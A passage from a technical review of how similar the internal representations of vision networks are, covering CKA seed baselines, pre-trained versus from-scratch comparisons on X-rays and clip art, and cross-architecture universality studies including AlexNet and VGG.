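The choice of test images affects the score even more. For the five-group ResNet-32 pair, CKA fell from 0.92 on CIFAR-10 images to 0.58 on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred other classes, and 0.31 on photographs of house numbers. The two-group pair scored 0.96, 0.70 and 0.37 on the same datasets. The weights were the same throughout, so a high seed baseline on familiar images does not guarantee agreement on unfamiliar ones.

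In *Measured or Real?*, Li and Ni (2026) trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 from three random seeds. In the penultimate layer, linear CKA between seeds was 0.852, and the agreement between distances was 0.823. Units with the same index had an average correlation of only 0.003. Li and Ni then found the rotation that best aligned one network with another on half of the test images. On the other half, this rotation raised the average correlation to 0.813, so the alignment held beyond the images used to fit it.

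The data and the quality of training can also change the baseline. *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025), a survey, cites a 2018 finding that networks that generalise well agree more across starting weights than overfitted ones do. *Signal-to-Noise Ratio and Sample Size Govern Representational Alignment in Neural Networks* (2026) derives the expected agreement for linear networks trained on separate samples of the same data. In these networks, agreement depends on how noisy the data are and doesn't rise steadily as the training set grows. Their training examples differ as well as their starting weights, so the result is only a partial guide to seed baselines. Neyshabur and colleagues found almost no similarity between from-scratch networks trained on chest X-rays.

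The baseline also depends on the layer. A consistency of 0.65 between a pre-trained and a from-scratch AlexNet would be slightly above the baseline in the first fully connected layer, where Mehrer and colleagues found 0.62 between seeds, but well below the baseline of 0.84 in the penultimate layer.

Changing only the training images can lower the score. Mehrer and colleagues trained more networks on separate sets of images from the same categories, and consistency fell about as much as it did when only the starting weights changed.

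## Pre-trained against from-scratch networks

If a network's starting weights still affect it after training, a fine-tuned network should resemble a from-scratch one less than two from-scratch networks resemble each other. Published comparisons differ on whether this happens, and differ even more on how similar any of these networks are to each other. The best evidence of similarity comes from networks trained separately on similar photographs, which had similar geometry in their early layers but not in their later ones. Most of these studies used ResNet-50, a 50-layer convolutional network, and none compared pre-trained and from-scratch versions of both AlexNet and VGG.

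### Near-zero scores on X-rays and clip art

In 2020, Neyshabur and colleagues fine-tuned copies of an ImageNet-pre-trained ResNet-50 on several target datasets and trained other ResNet-50s from scratch on the same images. The datasets included CheXpert, a collection of chest X-rays labelled for five conditions, and a set of clip art showing 345 kinds of object. Each training set had 50,000 images. They used CKA to compare the networks at the first convolutional layer and at the output of each of the four stages, which are groups of layers. The table gives the scores for chest X-rays.

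| Pair | First layer | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 | Stage 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two fine-tuned copies | 0.67 | 0.82 | 0.61 | 0.41 | 0.16 |
| Fine-tuned copy and its pre-trained original | 0.62 | 0.46 | 0.29 | 0.19 | 0.05 |
| Fine-tuned and from-scratch | 0.004 | 0.001 | 0.002 | 0.0003 | 0.08 |
| Two from-scratch | 0.002 | 0.009 | 0.0004 | 0.0004 | 0.04 |

The fine-tuned copies resemble each other, but every pair that includes a from-scratch network scores close to zero. On these figures, a fine-tuned network and a from-scratch one are about as dissimilar as two from-scratch networks. The mixed pair scores higher than the from-scratch pair in three of the five layers.

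Most of these scores are too low to rank, though. With 50,000 images and participation ratios of 20, unrelated layers would average 0.0004, which is as high as three of the values in the table. Only the last stage shows a clear relation. Neyshabur and colleagues report a similarity of 0.08 there, half the 0.16 between two fine-tuned copies, although they describe it as an order of magnitude lower.

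The clip-art networks showed much the same pattern. Two fine-tuned copies scored between 0.12 and 0.43, the mixed pair between 0.001 and 0.015, and two from-scratch networks between 0.001 and 0.009. Here the last stage also followed the pattern. Neyshabur and colleagues report a similar trend for photographs and quick line drawings.

### What the fine-tuned copies have in common

Fine-tuned copies inherit geometry from the same ImageNet weights, but they must also have changed in similar ways during fine-tuning. If each copy had kept part of the original's geometry and added unrelated changes of its own, the similarity score between the copies would be roughly the product of their scores with the original. In stage 1 of the X-ray networks, that product is 0.46 × 0.46, or 0.21, but the actual score is 0.82.

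Training on the target images evidently moved the weights of two fine-tuned copies of a network partly in the same direction. On chest X-rays, the distance between a fine-tuned copy's weights and the original's was 237. Two copies that had each moved that far in unrelated directions would be about 336 apart (237 × √2), but the actual distance was 200. On clip art, the same calculation predicts 222, and the actual distance was 178. Because both copies started from the same weights, the result doesn't show whether networks with separate starting weights would make the same changes.

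Neyshabur and colleagues also ran the weight-blending experiment described earlier across datasets. When they mixed the weights of one copy of the pre-trained network fine-tuned on clip art with those of another fine-tuned on photographs, performance rose at intermediate mixtures. They conclude that all the fine-tuned networks lie in one basin, a region of weight space where the loss stays low.

Blends of from-scratch networks performed badly, but this is only weak evidence that the networks have different geometry. A copy of a network with the units reordered within its layers has a CKA of 1 with the original in every layer. An equal blend of the two would still usually perform badly, because it would average the weights of unrelated units.

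### Different scores, similar mistakes

Neyshabur and colleagues also counted which test images each network got wrong. From their counts we can calculate the share of errors two networks have in common, which is the number of images both got wrong divided by the number at least one got wrong. The X-ray figures combine the five conditions.

| Pair | Errors in common, chest X-rays | Errors in common, clip art |
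|---|---|---|
| Two fine-tuned copies | 66% | 72% |
| Two from-scratch | 60% | 77% |
| Fine-tuned and from-scratch | 59% | 49% |

On X-rays, the mixed pair disagreed on 16,750 diagnoses, about as many as the two from-scratch networks (16,207), while the two fine-tuned copies disagreed on 13,093. The CKA scores rank the pairs in the same order but show much larger gaps. The from-scratch pair's CKA similarity was lower than the fine-tuned pair's by a factor that reached a thousand or more, but the two pairs' shares of common errors differ by only six percentage points.

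The clip-art figures are harder to interpret because the networks differed in accuracy. The fine-tuned network was right 74% of the time and the from-scratch one 58%. The from-scratch network missed 2,940 pictures that the fine-tuned one got right, and the reverse happened 521 times. Much of the low figure for the mixed pair therefore comes from the gap in accuracy.

The error counts for clip art don't support Neyshabur and colleagues' conclusion that from-scratch networks make different mistakes from one another. The two from-scratch networks disagreed on more pictures than the two fine-tuned copies (1,631 compared with 1,203), but they also made far more errors and shared a larger proportion of them. Cohen's kappa, which corrects agreement for chance, is about 0.77 for the from-scratch pair and 0.79 for the fine-tuned pair.

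Some pictures are hard for any network, so two networks can make the same mistakes without having the same geometry. Still, the from-scratch pair's CKA of only 0.001 in the last stage is odd. That stage feeds the classifier, so both networks had to separate the same 345 classes there, and shared class structure can be enough to produce a high CKA. A score this low would require the class directions to carry very little of the variance in at least one of the networks.

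### Why are the from-scratch scores so low?

Networks of the same design usually score far higher than this when they differ only in their random seed. Feng and colleagues found CKA above 0.9 on CIFAR-10, and Li and Ni found 0.85 in the penultimate layer on CIFAR-100. None of the obvious explanations accounts for the whole pattern.

The scores were just as low on clip art as on X-rays, so neither the nature of X-rays nor overfitting explains them. X-rays all look broadly alike, and the differences that matter for diagnosis are small and local, so networks might find many different ways to tell them apart. Overfitted networks may well agree less too, but Neyshabur and colleagues saw severe overfitting only on the X-rays.

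The network's design is a better candidate explanation. The ResNet-50 had no batch normalisation, which keeps each unit's responses on a standard scale during training. It used Fixup instead, which sets the starting weights so that a deep network can train without this step. Without batch normalisation, a few units or images might dominate the variance in deep layers. If a different image dominated each network, CKA would be almost zero, however similar the rest of the geometry was.

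That can't easily explain the first layer, where the two from-scratch X-ray networks scored 0.002. The filters there compute weighted sums of pixels, and pixel values have a limited range, so no single image can dominate to that extent. If the experimenter averages each map before the ReLU, the first layer should show strong agreement. On a grey image, a filter's average output is roughly the image's mean brightness multiplied by the sum of the filter's weights. Almost any two networks, trained or untrained, would then arrange the X-rays mainly by brightness, and CKA would be close to 1. Flattened maps should also have much in common, because both networks process the same X-rays, with the same bright areas.

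Two networks can have similar representations without any common training. In *Data-Efficient ConvNeXt Pretraining for High-Resolution Sentinel-1 GRD SAR Representation Learning*, Natsume, Yun and Yeo (2026) compared an untrained ConvNeXt, a recent type of convolutional network, with one pre-trained on satellite radar images. CKA in the third of four stages was between 0.64 and 0.70 on three of their four test sets. They averaged the feature maps, gave every unit the same variance and used the debiased estimator, so a shortage of images can't have inflated the scores. They attribute the similarity to the convolutional design, which produces spatially correlated features even without training. Networks pre-trained on part of the radar collection had a CKA of 0.83 to 0.88 with the network pre-trained on all of it. The study didn't compute CKA for a network trained from scratch on the target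 task, so it provides an untrained baseline but doesn't establish how similar pre-trained and from-scratch networks are.

The near-zero scores might therefore result from how CKA was calculated. The 2020 paper doesn't state which CKA estimator or input images it used, or how it treated the convolutional maps. Debiasing alone would not explain the scores, because it doesn't remove similarity between the layers that comes from the images themselves.

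Nearly the whole pattern would appear if the calculation mistakenly depended on the numbering of the units, which CKA is meant to ignore. Fine-tuned copies inherit their numbering from the original, so they would still score well. From-scratch networks have no common numbering, so they would score near zero from the first layer on, even if they arranged the images in the same way. This is conjecture, and nothing in the paper indicates that it happened. Running the public code on a network and a copy with its units reordered would be a quick test, since the correct score is 1.

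The near-zero scores may not be typical of from-scratch networks, since the discrepancy is still unexplained. The scores for fine-tuned copies are easier to believe, at least as evidence that these networks have a lot in common, because a study of paintings found the same kind of resemblance.

### Fine-tuning on paintings

Gonthier, Gousseau and Ladjal (2020), in *An analysis of the transfer learning of convolutional neural networks*, used InceptionV1, a 22-layer convolutional network, and a collection of 80,000 paintings in 25 styles. They averaged each feature map and then computed linear CKA. The CKA between a pre-trained network and its fine-tuned version averaged 0.77 across layers and fell with depth. The most similar networks were copies fine-tuned under different settings.

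Fine-tuning changed the network less when there were fewer images to train on. After fine-tuning on either of two smaller collections, with 5,955 and 8,629 paintings, the network's average CKA with the original was still about 0.9. The CKA scores for the large and small collections come from different sets of images, so the comparison is not exact, but the weights also moved roughly nine times as far on the large collection as on the small ones. A network that Gonthier and colleagues first trained from scratch on the large collection, instead of starting from ImageNet weights, also kept most of its geometry when fine-tuned on a small one, with scores of 0.83 and 0.79.

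Gonthier and colleagues note that their similarity scores for paintings are well above those for chest X-rays, by several orders of magnitude for from-scratch networks. They attribute this to paintings being more like natural photographs than X-rays are. That explanation has two problems. Clip art is also more like photographs than X-rays are, yet the clip-art networks had near-zero scores too, and in the first four layers of the table a copy fine-tuned on clip art was less similar to its original than one fine-tuned on X-rays. The from-scratch scores for paintings also compare a trained network with its own random starting state, so they include similarity inherited from that state, whereas the near-zero scores compare two separate networks.

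Fine-tuned copies of a network could have high CKA with each other even when individual filters had learned different things. Gonthier and colleagues generated the picture that most strongly activated a given filter. For one filter in the middle of the network, this picture contained houses in some copies and flowers in another, although all the copies started from the same weights.

### Large networks and their lowest layers

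Raghu, Kleinberg and colleagues (2019) studied a similar question in *Transfusion*, a year before the X-ray comparison with CKA, using canonical correlation. They trained networks on about 250,000 photographs of the retina and on chest X-rays. Two of the designs, ResNet-50 and Inception-v3, were standard ImageNet networks. The other four were simple convolutional networks with between about a third and a twentieth as many weights. To keep the calculation manageable, they treated each position in a feature map as a separate sample and compared random selections of positions and filters.

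Among large networks, a fine-tuned and a from-scratch network were noticeably less similar in their top two layers or stages than two from-scratch networks were. The gap was much smaller among small networks. The result for large networks is the clearest sign that pre-training can change a representation more than a different seed does. But CCA weights small and large components equally, so the extra difference may lie outside the dominant structure.

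Raghu and colleagues explain the effect of size by how far training moves the weights. In ResNet-50's first layer, the similarity of two networks before training predicted their similarity afterwards well, with an R² of 0.75 in one set of comparisons and 0.84 in another. The comparisons covered pairs with two random starts and pairs with one pre-trained start. A small network showed no such relation. The large network's lowest layer therefore stays close to its starting weights, even when they are random, and a difference between two trained networks may be left over from their starting weights.

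Their layer-by-layer scores for ResNet-50 show where inheritance matters most.

| Layer | Two fine-tuned copies | Two from-scratch | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| First convolution | 0.865 | 0.647 | 0.218 |
| Block 1 | 0.559 | 0.369 | 0.190 |
| Block 2 | 0.421 | 0.277 | 0.144 |
| Block 3 | 0.343 | 0.256 | 0.087 |
| Block 4 | 0.313 | 0.276 | 0.037 |

The benefit of a common starting point shrinks steadily with depth and is almost gone by the last block. In the first layer of a small network, the benefit was 0.10, about half that in ResNet-50.

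Random filters could produce much of the from-scratch score of 0.647. The first layer has 64 filters, and each covers a patch of 7 by 7 pixels in three colours, or 147 numbers. Two random 64-dimensional subspaces of a 147-dimensional space have an average squared cosine of 64/147, or 0.44, which corresponds to a typical correlation of about 0.66. The exact baseline depends on the number of filters sampled and on how strongly neighbouring pixels correlate. Still, the score is no evidence that the two networks learned the same filters.

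The first-layer filters suggest that the pre-trained and from-scratch networks didn't learn the same features. After training from scratch on retinal photographs, ResNet-50 still had first-layer filters that looked much like its random initial ones. A small network's filters changed more, but none became the striped edge detectors, known as Gabor filters, that are typical of networks trained on everyday photographs. When the small network started from ImageNet weights, training erased some of the Gabor filters already there.

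### Networks trained on different photographs

In every comparison so far between a fine-tuned network and a from-scratch one, both networks trained on the same target images. Kornblith and colleagues used CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 to run a small version of a more demanding test, which compares a from-scratch network with a pre-trained one that has not been fine-tuned. If CIFAR-10 is the target dataset, a network trained only on CIFAR-100 serves as the pre-trained network.

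Kornblith and colleagues trained ten networks on CIFAR-10 and ten on CIFAR-100, each from separate random weights, then used CKA to compare the same layer across networks on test images from both datasets. Networks trained on different datasets had similar representations in their early layers but not in their later ones. Similarity with untrained networks was much lower, so the early-layer similarity wasn't just a result of the architecture and the images.

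This is evidence of convergence, because the networks shared neither starting weights nor training images. But it is a fairly easy case, since both datasets consist of small colour photographs of everyday things and all the networks had the same design. ImageNet and chest X-rays differ from each other much more than these two datasets do.

Gonthier and colleagues found that a network trained from scratch on paintings developed the same kind of low-level filters as one trained on ImageNet, which is some visual evidence that early layers also agree across a wider gap in training data. The pictures that activated its middle and upper layers were much harder to interpret than those for the pre-trained network. Looking at filters is less exact than measuring geometry, but the result fits the CIFAR comparison.

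This seems to conflict with the findings on retinal photographs, where the early layers of from-scratch and pre-trained networks looked different. How much the layers changed during training may explain part of the conflict. Two early layers can converge only if training moves them away from their random starting weights, and in ResNet-50 it barely did. The small network's first layer did change, and its filters from the two starting points looked more alike than ResNet-50's did, though they were not the usual edge detectors. Early layers may converge on filters that suit the training images. If so, networks trained on photographs of objects would arrive at one set of filters, and networks trained on retinal photographs would arrive at another.

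### Equal accuracy without equal geometry

Two networks can perform about equally well and still have different representations. On the retinal photographs, a fine-tuned ResNet-50 scored 96.7% and a from-scratch one 96.4% on a standard measure of how well a test separates patients with a disease from those without it. Yet their top layers differed by more than a change of random seed would explain, at least when measured with CCA.

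He, Girshick and Dollár showed in 2018 that training directly on the target data can match fine-tuning a pre-trained network on various tasks. Mathis, Biasi and colleagues (2019), in *Pretraining boosts out-of-domain robustness for pose estimation*, confirmed this for networks that locate 22 body parts in videos of horses, but only for horses that had appeared in the training data. They report that pre-training gave a twofold advantage on other horses, even though the from-scratch networks trained for six times as many steps, on a schedule chosen to work well on those horses. The networks therefore differed in a way that accuracy on familiar horses did not show.

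Comparing networks of equal accuracy also restricts the choice of dataset. In *What Makes Transfer Learning Work For Medical Images*, Matsoukas, Fredin Haslum and colleagues (2022) measured the benefit of ImageNet weights on five medical datasets. As a third starting point, they used random weights with the same mean and variance in each layer as the pre-trained ones, but without the learned features. The table gives their ResNet-50 results on two of the datasets, each with a different performance measure.

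| Starting weights | Chest X-rays (224,316 images) | Skin lesions (about 25,000 images) |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.796 | 0.664 |
| Random, with pre-trained mean and variance | 0.794 | 0.635 |
| Pre-trained | 0.800 | 0.795 |

Matsoukas and colleagues found that pre-training helps least when the target dataset is large and looks unlike ImageNet, as with the chest X-rays, and much more when the dataset is smaller and closer to ImageNet, as with the skin lesions.

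This makes the published comparisons of geometry hard to generalise. The X-ray networks were nearly equal in accuracy, but ImageNet weights made little difference in that setting. The clip-art networks differed in accuracy by 16 percentage points, so a low similarity score could mean that the from-scratch network had found a different solution or had learned less. A better test would be to train both kinds of network on enough ordinary photographs for their accuracies to match, with several seeds of each.

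## AlexNet, VGG and later designs compared

The pre-trained versions of AlexNet and VGG were both trained on ImageNet, so comparing them mainly tests the effect of architecture. Most of the published evidence comes from larger groups of networks, some of which don't use convolution. It shows that different designs share some structure, but how much depends heavily on the criterion used for a match.

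### One leading direction

Liu and colleagues based their main comparison on the leading direction of each network's activations, which they call the P-vector. It is the first left singular vector of one layer's activation matrix and has one entry per image. For a classifier, they use the inputs to the final fully connected layer. For an autoencoder, which learns to compress images and rebuild them, they use the bottleneck layer, which holds the compressed version.

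The main experiments used CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, with five seeds for each kind of network. They covered convolutional classifiers, autoencoders and networks trained on unlabelled images. Most angles between trained networks were around 10 degrees, with cosines above 0.985. Networks trained on ImageNet gave similar results.

The angle between a network's P-vector and that of a fully trained network usually fell from 70–80 degrees to about 10 degrees during training. For one method, which uses labels to pull images of the same class together, it fell only to about 30 degrees. The 70–80 degrees is the largest angle during the first pass through the training data. The angle rises before it falls in that pass, so it is smaller in untrained networks.

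### What happens without centring

Liu and colleagues describe no centring step, so the P-vector may mostly record the average response.

Suppose two networks have one unit each and process images of a dog, a wolf, a car and a truck. The first network responds with 10, 10, 9 and 9, so it separates animals from vehicles. The second responds with 10, 9, 10 and 9, so it groups the dog with the car and the wolf with the truck. The uncentred cosine between the two sets of responses is 361/362, or 0.997, an angle of about 4 degrees. After centring, the cosine is 0.

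The same thing can happen in real classifiers. The layer before the output usually follows a ReLU, so its responses are never negative, and neither are the entries of its P-vector (apart from an arbitrary overall sign). If the entries of two P-vectors vary independently around their means, with a standard deviation equal to a fraction c of the mean, the expected cosine is about

1 / (1 + c²)

The baseline is 0.80 if c is 0.5, and 0.985 if c is only 0.12. Liu and colleagues checked that the entries were not all identical, but this doesn't rule out a high baseline. Their argument that two random vectors with 50,000 entries would be almost orthogonal holds for vectors with a mean near zero, but not for vectors whose entries are all positive. Shuffling one network's images would give the correct baseline.

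The variance figures also suggest that the features were uncentred. In what appears to be a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-10, the first direction carries 56.7% of the total, the next nine carry between 8.2% and 3.1% each, and the eleventh carries 0.1%. Ten well-separated classes would produce this pattern without centring, because one direction would capture the average response and nine would capture the differences between classes. With centring, the sharp drop should come after the ninth direction rather than the tenth.

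If this reading is right, the dominant structure that CKA measures lies mostly in directions two to ten, which carry 97% of what remains after the first. Liu and colleagues found no convergence when they compared directions two to six one at a time, but this is weak evidence of disagreement because directions with similar variances can swap places. A better test would measure the overlap between the whole groups of nine directions.

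The angles are wide early in training, so positive entries don't always produce a small angle. Even so, the cosines near 1 are weak evidence that different designs share the same dominant structure.

### Predicting one network's components from another

Chen and Bonner (2024), in *Universal Dimensions of Visual Representation*, gave every principal component in a network a universality score, which measures how well other networks can predict it. Their main comparison of architectures used 19 networks trained to classify ImageNet photographs. Eleven were convolutional, including AlexNet and VGG16, and six were transformers, which use attention to combine information from different parts of an image. The other two were MLP-Mixers, which do this with ordinary fully connected layers.

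They took the largest response in each feature map, which discards its position. They then found the principal components of each sampled layer from 72,128 photographs of everyday scenes and used 872 other photographs for scoring. To score a component of AlexNet, for example, they fit a linear regression, with a penalty on large weights, to predict each photograph's position along that component from the activations of VGG16. They fit it on four fifths of the scoring photographs and measured the correlation between predicted and actual positions on the rest, repeating this until every photograph had been in the test set. They did the same with the other 17 networks and took the median correlation as the score.

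A score near 1 means that most of the other networks contain the information needed to place the images along that component, while a score near 0 means that most don't, or that the regression couldn't find it. Chen and Bonner applied the method to five sets of networks.

| What differs | Networks | Components scored |
|---|---|---|
| Seed | 20 trained ResNet-18s | 36,596 |
| Architecture | 19 ImageNet classifiers | 149,743 |
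| Training task | 9 ResNet-50s | 43,132 |
| Seed, without training | 20 untrained ResNet-18s | 9,413 |
| Training images | 4 AlexNet variants | 2,758 |

In the architecture set, most components scored close to 0, while a small group scored very high. The distribution looked much the same when only the seed or the training task differed. Changing the architecture therefore didn't seem to remove the components that networks of one design share. The comparison between sets is only approximate, because the networks with different seeds were trained on a smaller dataset.

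Two networks can share most of their geometry and have a high CKA even when many components score low, because each component counts once, whether it accounts for half of a layer's variance or almost none. Weak relations are also hard to detect when each regression is fitted to about 700 photographs, so some low-scoring components may have counterparts that the method missed.

The components with the most variance tended to be the most universal, but there were many exceptions. Chen and Bonner divided the components into three groups by rank, and some of the top ten had universality scores as low as those of components in the third group. The top few components are therefore a reasonable place to look for shared structure, though high variance doesn't guarantee that other networks have the same component.

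To find out what the universal components represent, Chen and Bonner took the 100 highest-scoring ones from the last hidden layers of the ResNet-50s trained on different tasks. A two-dimensional map based on these components grouped photographs of people, animals, food and sports. Distances on the map correlated at 0.35 with distances based on the meaning of the photographs' captions. For the 100 lowest-scoring components, the correlation was 0.00.

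Untrained networks also had components that predicted one another well, but these mostly reflected simple properties such as gradual changes in brightness. The correlation with the captions was only 0.03. High predictability alone is therefore not evidence of learning, although the components shared among trained networks clearly differed in content from those shared among untrained ones.

The four AlexNet variants learned without labels, each from a different image collection: ImageNet, more complex scenes, places or faces. They still had a small group of strongly shared components. Chen and Bonner call this analysis preliminary, but it shows that some agreement can remain despite a large change in the training images.

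### A generous definition of a match

The regression can use any layer of the other network, so a component from AlexNet's third layer could have its counterpart in VGG16's tenth or depend on information from several layers. This avoids having to decide which layers correspond, but the score doesn't show whether AlexNet and VGG16 have the same geometry at any particular depth.

The regression also doesn't require the component to have much variance in the other network. In the earlier case (b), every component in one network would be perfectly predictable from the other, even though CKA was only 0.26. A high universality score shows that the distinction can be recovered from other networks, but it may account for much less of their variance.

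Chen and Bonner tried a stricter version on the ResNet-18s with different seeds. Instead of fitting a regression, they matched each component to the single unit in the other network that correlated best with it. The scores fell, as expected, but still correlated strongly with the original scores. Making the match less flexible therefore lowered the estimated agreement but had little effect on which components ranked as most widely shared.

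### Fifty dimensions in 162 networks

*Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (Mahner, Lam and colleagues, 2026) is the most extensive comparison. It covers 162 networks, all but one of them trained, including AlexNet, VGG16 and many more recent designs. Of these, 99 are convolutional networks, 51 are transformers, 9 are MLP-Mixers and 3 are hybrids. The training tasks include classifying objects, estimating depth and matching pictures to captions.

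All the networks processed the same 22,248 photographs, with 12 from each of 1,854 object categories. The main analysis used the penultimate layer, just before the output, and had four steps:

1. Compute the similarity between every pair of photographs with an RBF kernel.
2. Approximate the table of similarities as WWᵀ, where W has 50 columns and no negative entries. Each column is a dimension that gives every photograph a loading of zero or more.
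3. For each pair of networks, match their dimensions one to one so that the sum of the squared cosines is as high as possible.
4. Correct each squared cosine for chance agreement by shuffling the photographs, then average the results over the other 161 networks.

Unlike principal components, these dimensions don't have to be at right angles. One might have high loadings for food and another for green plants, and a photograph of a salad could score high on both. Because of the kernel, the method gives less weight to the broadest separations than linear CKA does.

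The scores for individual dimensions ranged from 0.0003 to 0.54, with an average of 0.196. Repeating the factorisation of a single network gave a median agreement of 0.84, which sets a rough upper limit. Even the most widely shared dimension reached only 64% of that limit.

The 0.84 limit comes from factorising the same trained network several times. Networks with the same architecture trained from different seeds would probably agree less, as Mahner and colleagues acknowledge. Without a measurement of that agreement, we can't tell how much of the gap between 0.196 and 0.84 comes from architecture and how much would appear between two AlexNets trained from different seeds.

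One-to-one matching may also lower the scores. Suppose one network has a dimension for pets, while another has one for dogs and one for cats. If there are equally many dogs and cats and all the loadings are equal, the squared cosine between the pet dimension and either of the others is 0.5. Adding the dog and cat dimensions would reproduce the pet dimension exactly, but the score counts only the best single match. Allowing several dimensions to share a partner raised the scores by only 0.012 on average, so competition for partners explains little of the disagreement. But sharing partners doesn't remove the 0.5 limit in the pet example, because each dimension is still matched to only one other.

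### What the shared dimensions contain

Mahner and colleagues asked people to label 1,059 representative dimensions after looking at the 64 photographs with the highest loadings on each, limited to one per category. Raters found no clear theme in 78% of the least universal dimensions, compared with 4% of the most universal. Of the most universal dimensions, 80% involved an object or concept, sometimes with a visual property such as colour.

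For the most universal tenth of dimensions, about 78% of the variation in loadings was between categories of photographs. For the least universal tenth, about 71% was within categories, for example between photographs of the same object from different viewpoints. Networks of different designs therefore seem to agree more about broad kinds of object than about how pictures of one object differ.

But the network-specific dimensions contributed as much to the networks' similarity tables as the universal ones did. When Mahner and colleagues removed one dimension at a time, the resulting loss of accuracy in reproducing the table had almost no correlation with the dimension's universality (0.01 across all dimensions).

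This differs from Chen and Bonner's finding that components with more variance tend to be more universal. The two results don't contradict each other, because principal components concentrate as much variance as possible in the first few directions, while the 50 non-negative dimensions divide the structure into overlapping groups of photographs. Still, the result from the 50 dimensions counts against assuming that what networks share must also be what matters most in each one's geometry.

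Mahner and colleagues repeated the analysis at earlier points in the networks. Average universality fell from 0.377 near the input to 0.349 in the middle, 0.243 near the end and 0.196 in the penultimate layer. This decline fits the earlier finding that networks trained on different photographs agree mostly in their early layers, though they caution that each average is relative to the other networks at the same depth. Chen and Bonner found no strong effect of depth, possibly because their regressions could use information from every layer.

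### Noise, pixels and untrained networks

To test whether the scores could arise without training, Mahner and colleagues applied the same procedure to random numbers, the 50 leading components of the raw pixels, and untrained versions of 79 architectures. The table gives the average universality.

| Representation | Compared with | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Trained networks | the other networks in the study | 0.196 |
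| Random noise | the 162 networks | 0.030 |
| Pixels | the 162 networks | 0.031 |
| Untrained networks | the 162 networks | 0.047 |
| Untrained networks | one another | 0.223 |

The score for noise was slightly above zero because the correction for chance sets low scores to zero instead of letting them go negative. The pixels scored barely higher than noise, so the agreement among trained networks does not simply reflect the largest differences between the pictures. Untrained networks also had little in common with trained ones.

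In the last row, the untrained networks agreed with one another about as well as the trained networks did. The two averages come from different groups of networks, so the small difference between them isn't meaningful. But a score of around 0.2 can arise without any learning, so it doesn't measure how much training makes networks converge.

The low score between trained and untrained networks is more informative because it shows that training replaced the structure that untrained networks share with a different one that many trained networks share. These controls cover only the penultimate layer, so the higher agreement near the input could come much more from the pixels and the architecture.

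### How much difference does architecture make?

Mahner and colleagues averaged each network's 50 scores and compared groups of networks that differed mainly in one respect. Among 64 networks trained to classify the same ImageNet categories, architecture type had no statistically significant effect on average universality. It explained an estimated 7% of the variation between networks, but the confidence interval extends to 29%, so the data don't rule out a moderate effect.

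This test measures whether convolutional networks, as a group, have more universal dimensions than transformers or MLP-Mixers, not whether two convolutional networks resemble each other more than either resembles a transformer. Convolutional networks and transformers could both have an average score of 0.2 even if every network matched others of its own kind much better.

Mahner and colleagues also recomputed each network's universality using only networks from other architecture classes, and the new scores had a correlation of 0.83 with the originals. A network with widely shared dimensions therefore usually shares them beyond its own class. The correlation shows that the order of the networks stayed similar, but not whether all the scores fell when networks from the same class were excluded.

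The training task had a clearer effect. Twenty-five networks with the same ResNet-50 architecture were trained on the same images for different tasks. Their group averages were only 0.05 to 0.12, compared with a median of 0.22 for all the networks. Among these 25, the network trained to classify objects scored highest and the one trained to remove noise from pictures scored lowest. Mahner and colleagues attribute the whole group's low scores to its narrow training.

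"Universal" here means common among the 162 networks tested, so the choice of networks affects the result. At least 64 of them are ImageNet classifiers, so a dimension useful for recognising objects has many possible counterparts. If most of the networks had learned to estimate depth, dimensions related to depth would probably have scored higher.

Using a larger set of training images made little difference. Six networks trained on about 1,000 ImageNet categories had nearly the same universality as six trained on about 21,000. Narrowing the subject matter had an effect in a small comparison of four networks. The one trained only on faces scored 0.056, while those trained on varied pictures of objects scored 0.102 to 0.106.

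More accurate networks did not have more universal dimensions. Across the 101 networks with a known ImageNet accuracy, the rank correlation between accuracy and universality was −0.04. The number of weights was also almost unrelated to universality. An older network such as AlexNet is therefore not necessarily an outlier just because it is less accurate than newer ones.

### Why some measures find agreement everywhere

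We can test a similarity measure by checking whether it separates families of networks. Pairs from the same family, such as two VGGs, should usually score higher than a VGG paired with a transformer. If they don't, a high score between families is weak evidence that their representations are similar.

Suppose one measure gives an average similarity of 0.97 for pairs of networks within families and 0.96 for pairs across families, while scores in each group typically vary by 0.02. A second measure gives averages of 0.80 and 0.50, with a typical variation of 0.05. The gap between the averages is half the typical variation for the first measure and six times that variation for the second. If we used only the first measure, we might conclude that all the networks had almost the same representation, even though the second would show a clear division between families in the same data.

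A similarity measure can fail to separate network families because it ignores too many differences, or because something common to all networks dominates its scores. For example, a regression with flexible weights may hide differences in how strongly two networks express the same information, and an uncentred cosine may be high because every network responds positively to every image. Separating families well doesn't prove that a measure is right, because its scores might reflect layer width, which also differs between families.

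The three studies define a match in very different ways.

| Study | What it compares | What counts as agreement | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | one leading direction, apparently uncentred | a small angle | cosines mostly above 0.985 |
| Chen and Bonner | each principal component with all sampled layers of another network | accurate linear prediction | a few components near 1, most near 0 |
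| Mahner and colleagues | 50 non-negative dimensions from one layer | a close match with one other dimension | average of 0.196, maximum of 0.54 |

These numbers measure different quantities. The choice of measure affects the order of networks or dimensions less than it affects the level of agreement. Mahner and colleagues found a correlation of 0.89 between networks' ranks on universality and on CKA, and a correlation of 0.82 between scores for single dimensions and a regression-based version of those scores. Researchers using different measures can therefore agree fairly well about which networks or dimensions are more typical, but still disagree about whether the networks are nearly alike or mostly different.

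*The Cross-Architecture Substrate*, the 2026 preprint that stacks features from several networks into 5,888 dimensions, provides even less direct evidence. Its main score compares kinds of image within the pooled features and doesn't compare the networks with each other. Because each network supplies its own columns, two kinds of image could vary along similar directions in the pooled features even if each network arranged the images differently. The preprint has a single author, and its first and later versions report opposite results against LogME, a method for predicting how well a pre-trained network will suit a new task. It should carry little weight in deciding whether AlexNet and VGG share a geometry.

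### AlexNet and VGG in the larger comparisons

Chen and Bonner studied both AlexNet and VGG16, as did Mahner and colleagues, but the main scores in both studies combine comparisons across many networks. In Chen and Bonner's set, an AlexNet component with a universality score near 1 is highly predictable from at least half of the other 18 networks. VGG16 is probably one of the networks that predict it well, but the score doesn't guarantee it.

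Chen and Bonner also plotted each network separately and found highly universal components in all of them, including AlexNet and VGG16. The two therefore probably share some important distinctions. A high CKA would require those distinctions to carry similar shares of the variance in both networks, which this finding doesn't establish.

A direct test would compute centred CKA and subspace overlap for several AlexNets and several VGG16s, using the same photographs and layers chosen in advance. It would then compare the scores between the two designs with the scores within each design, between networks trained from different random seeds.

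## Where shared structure comes from

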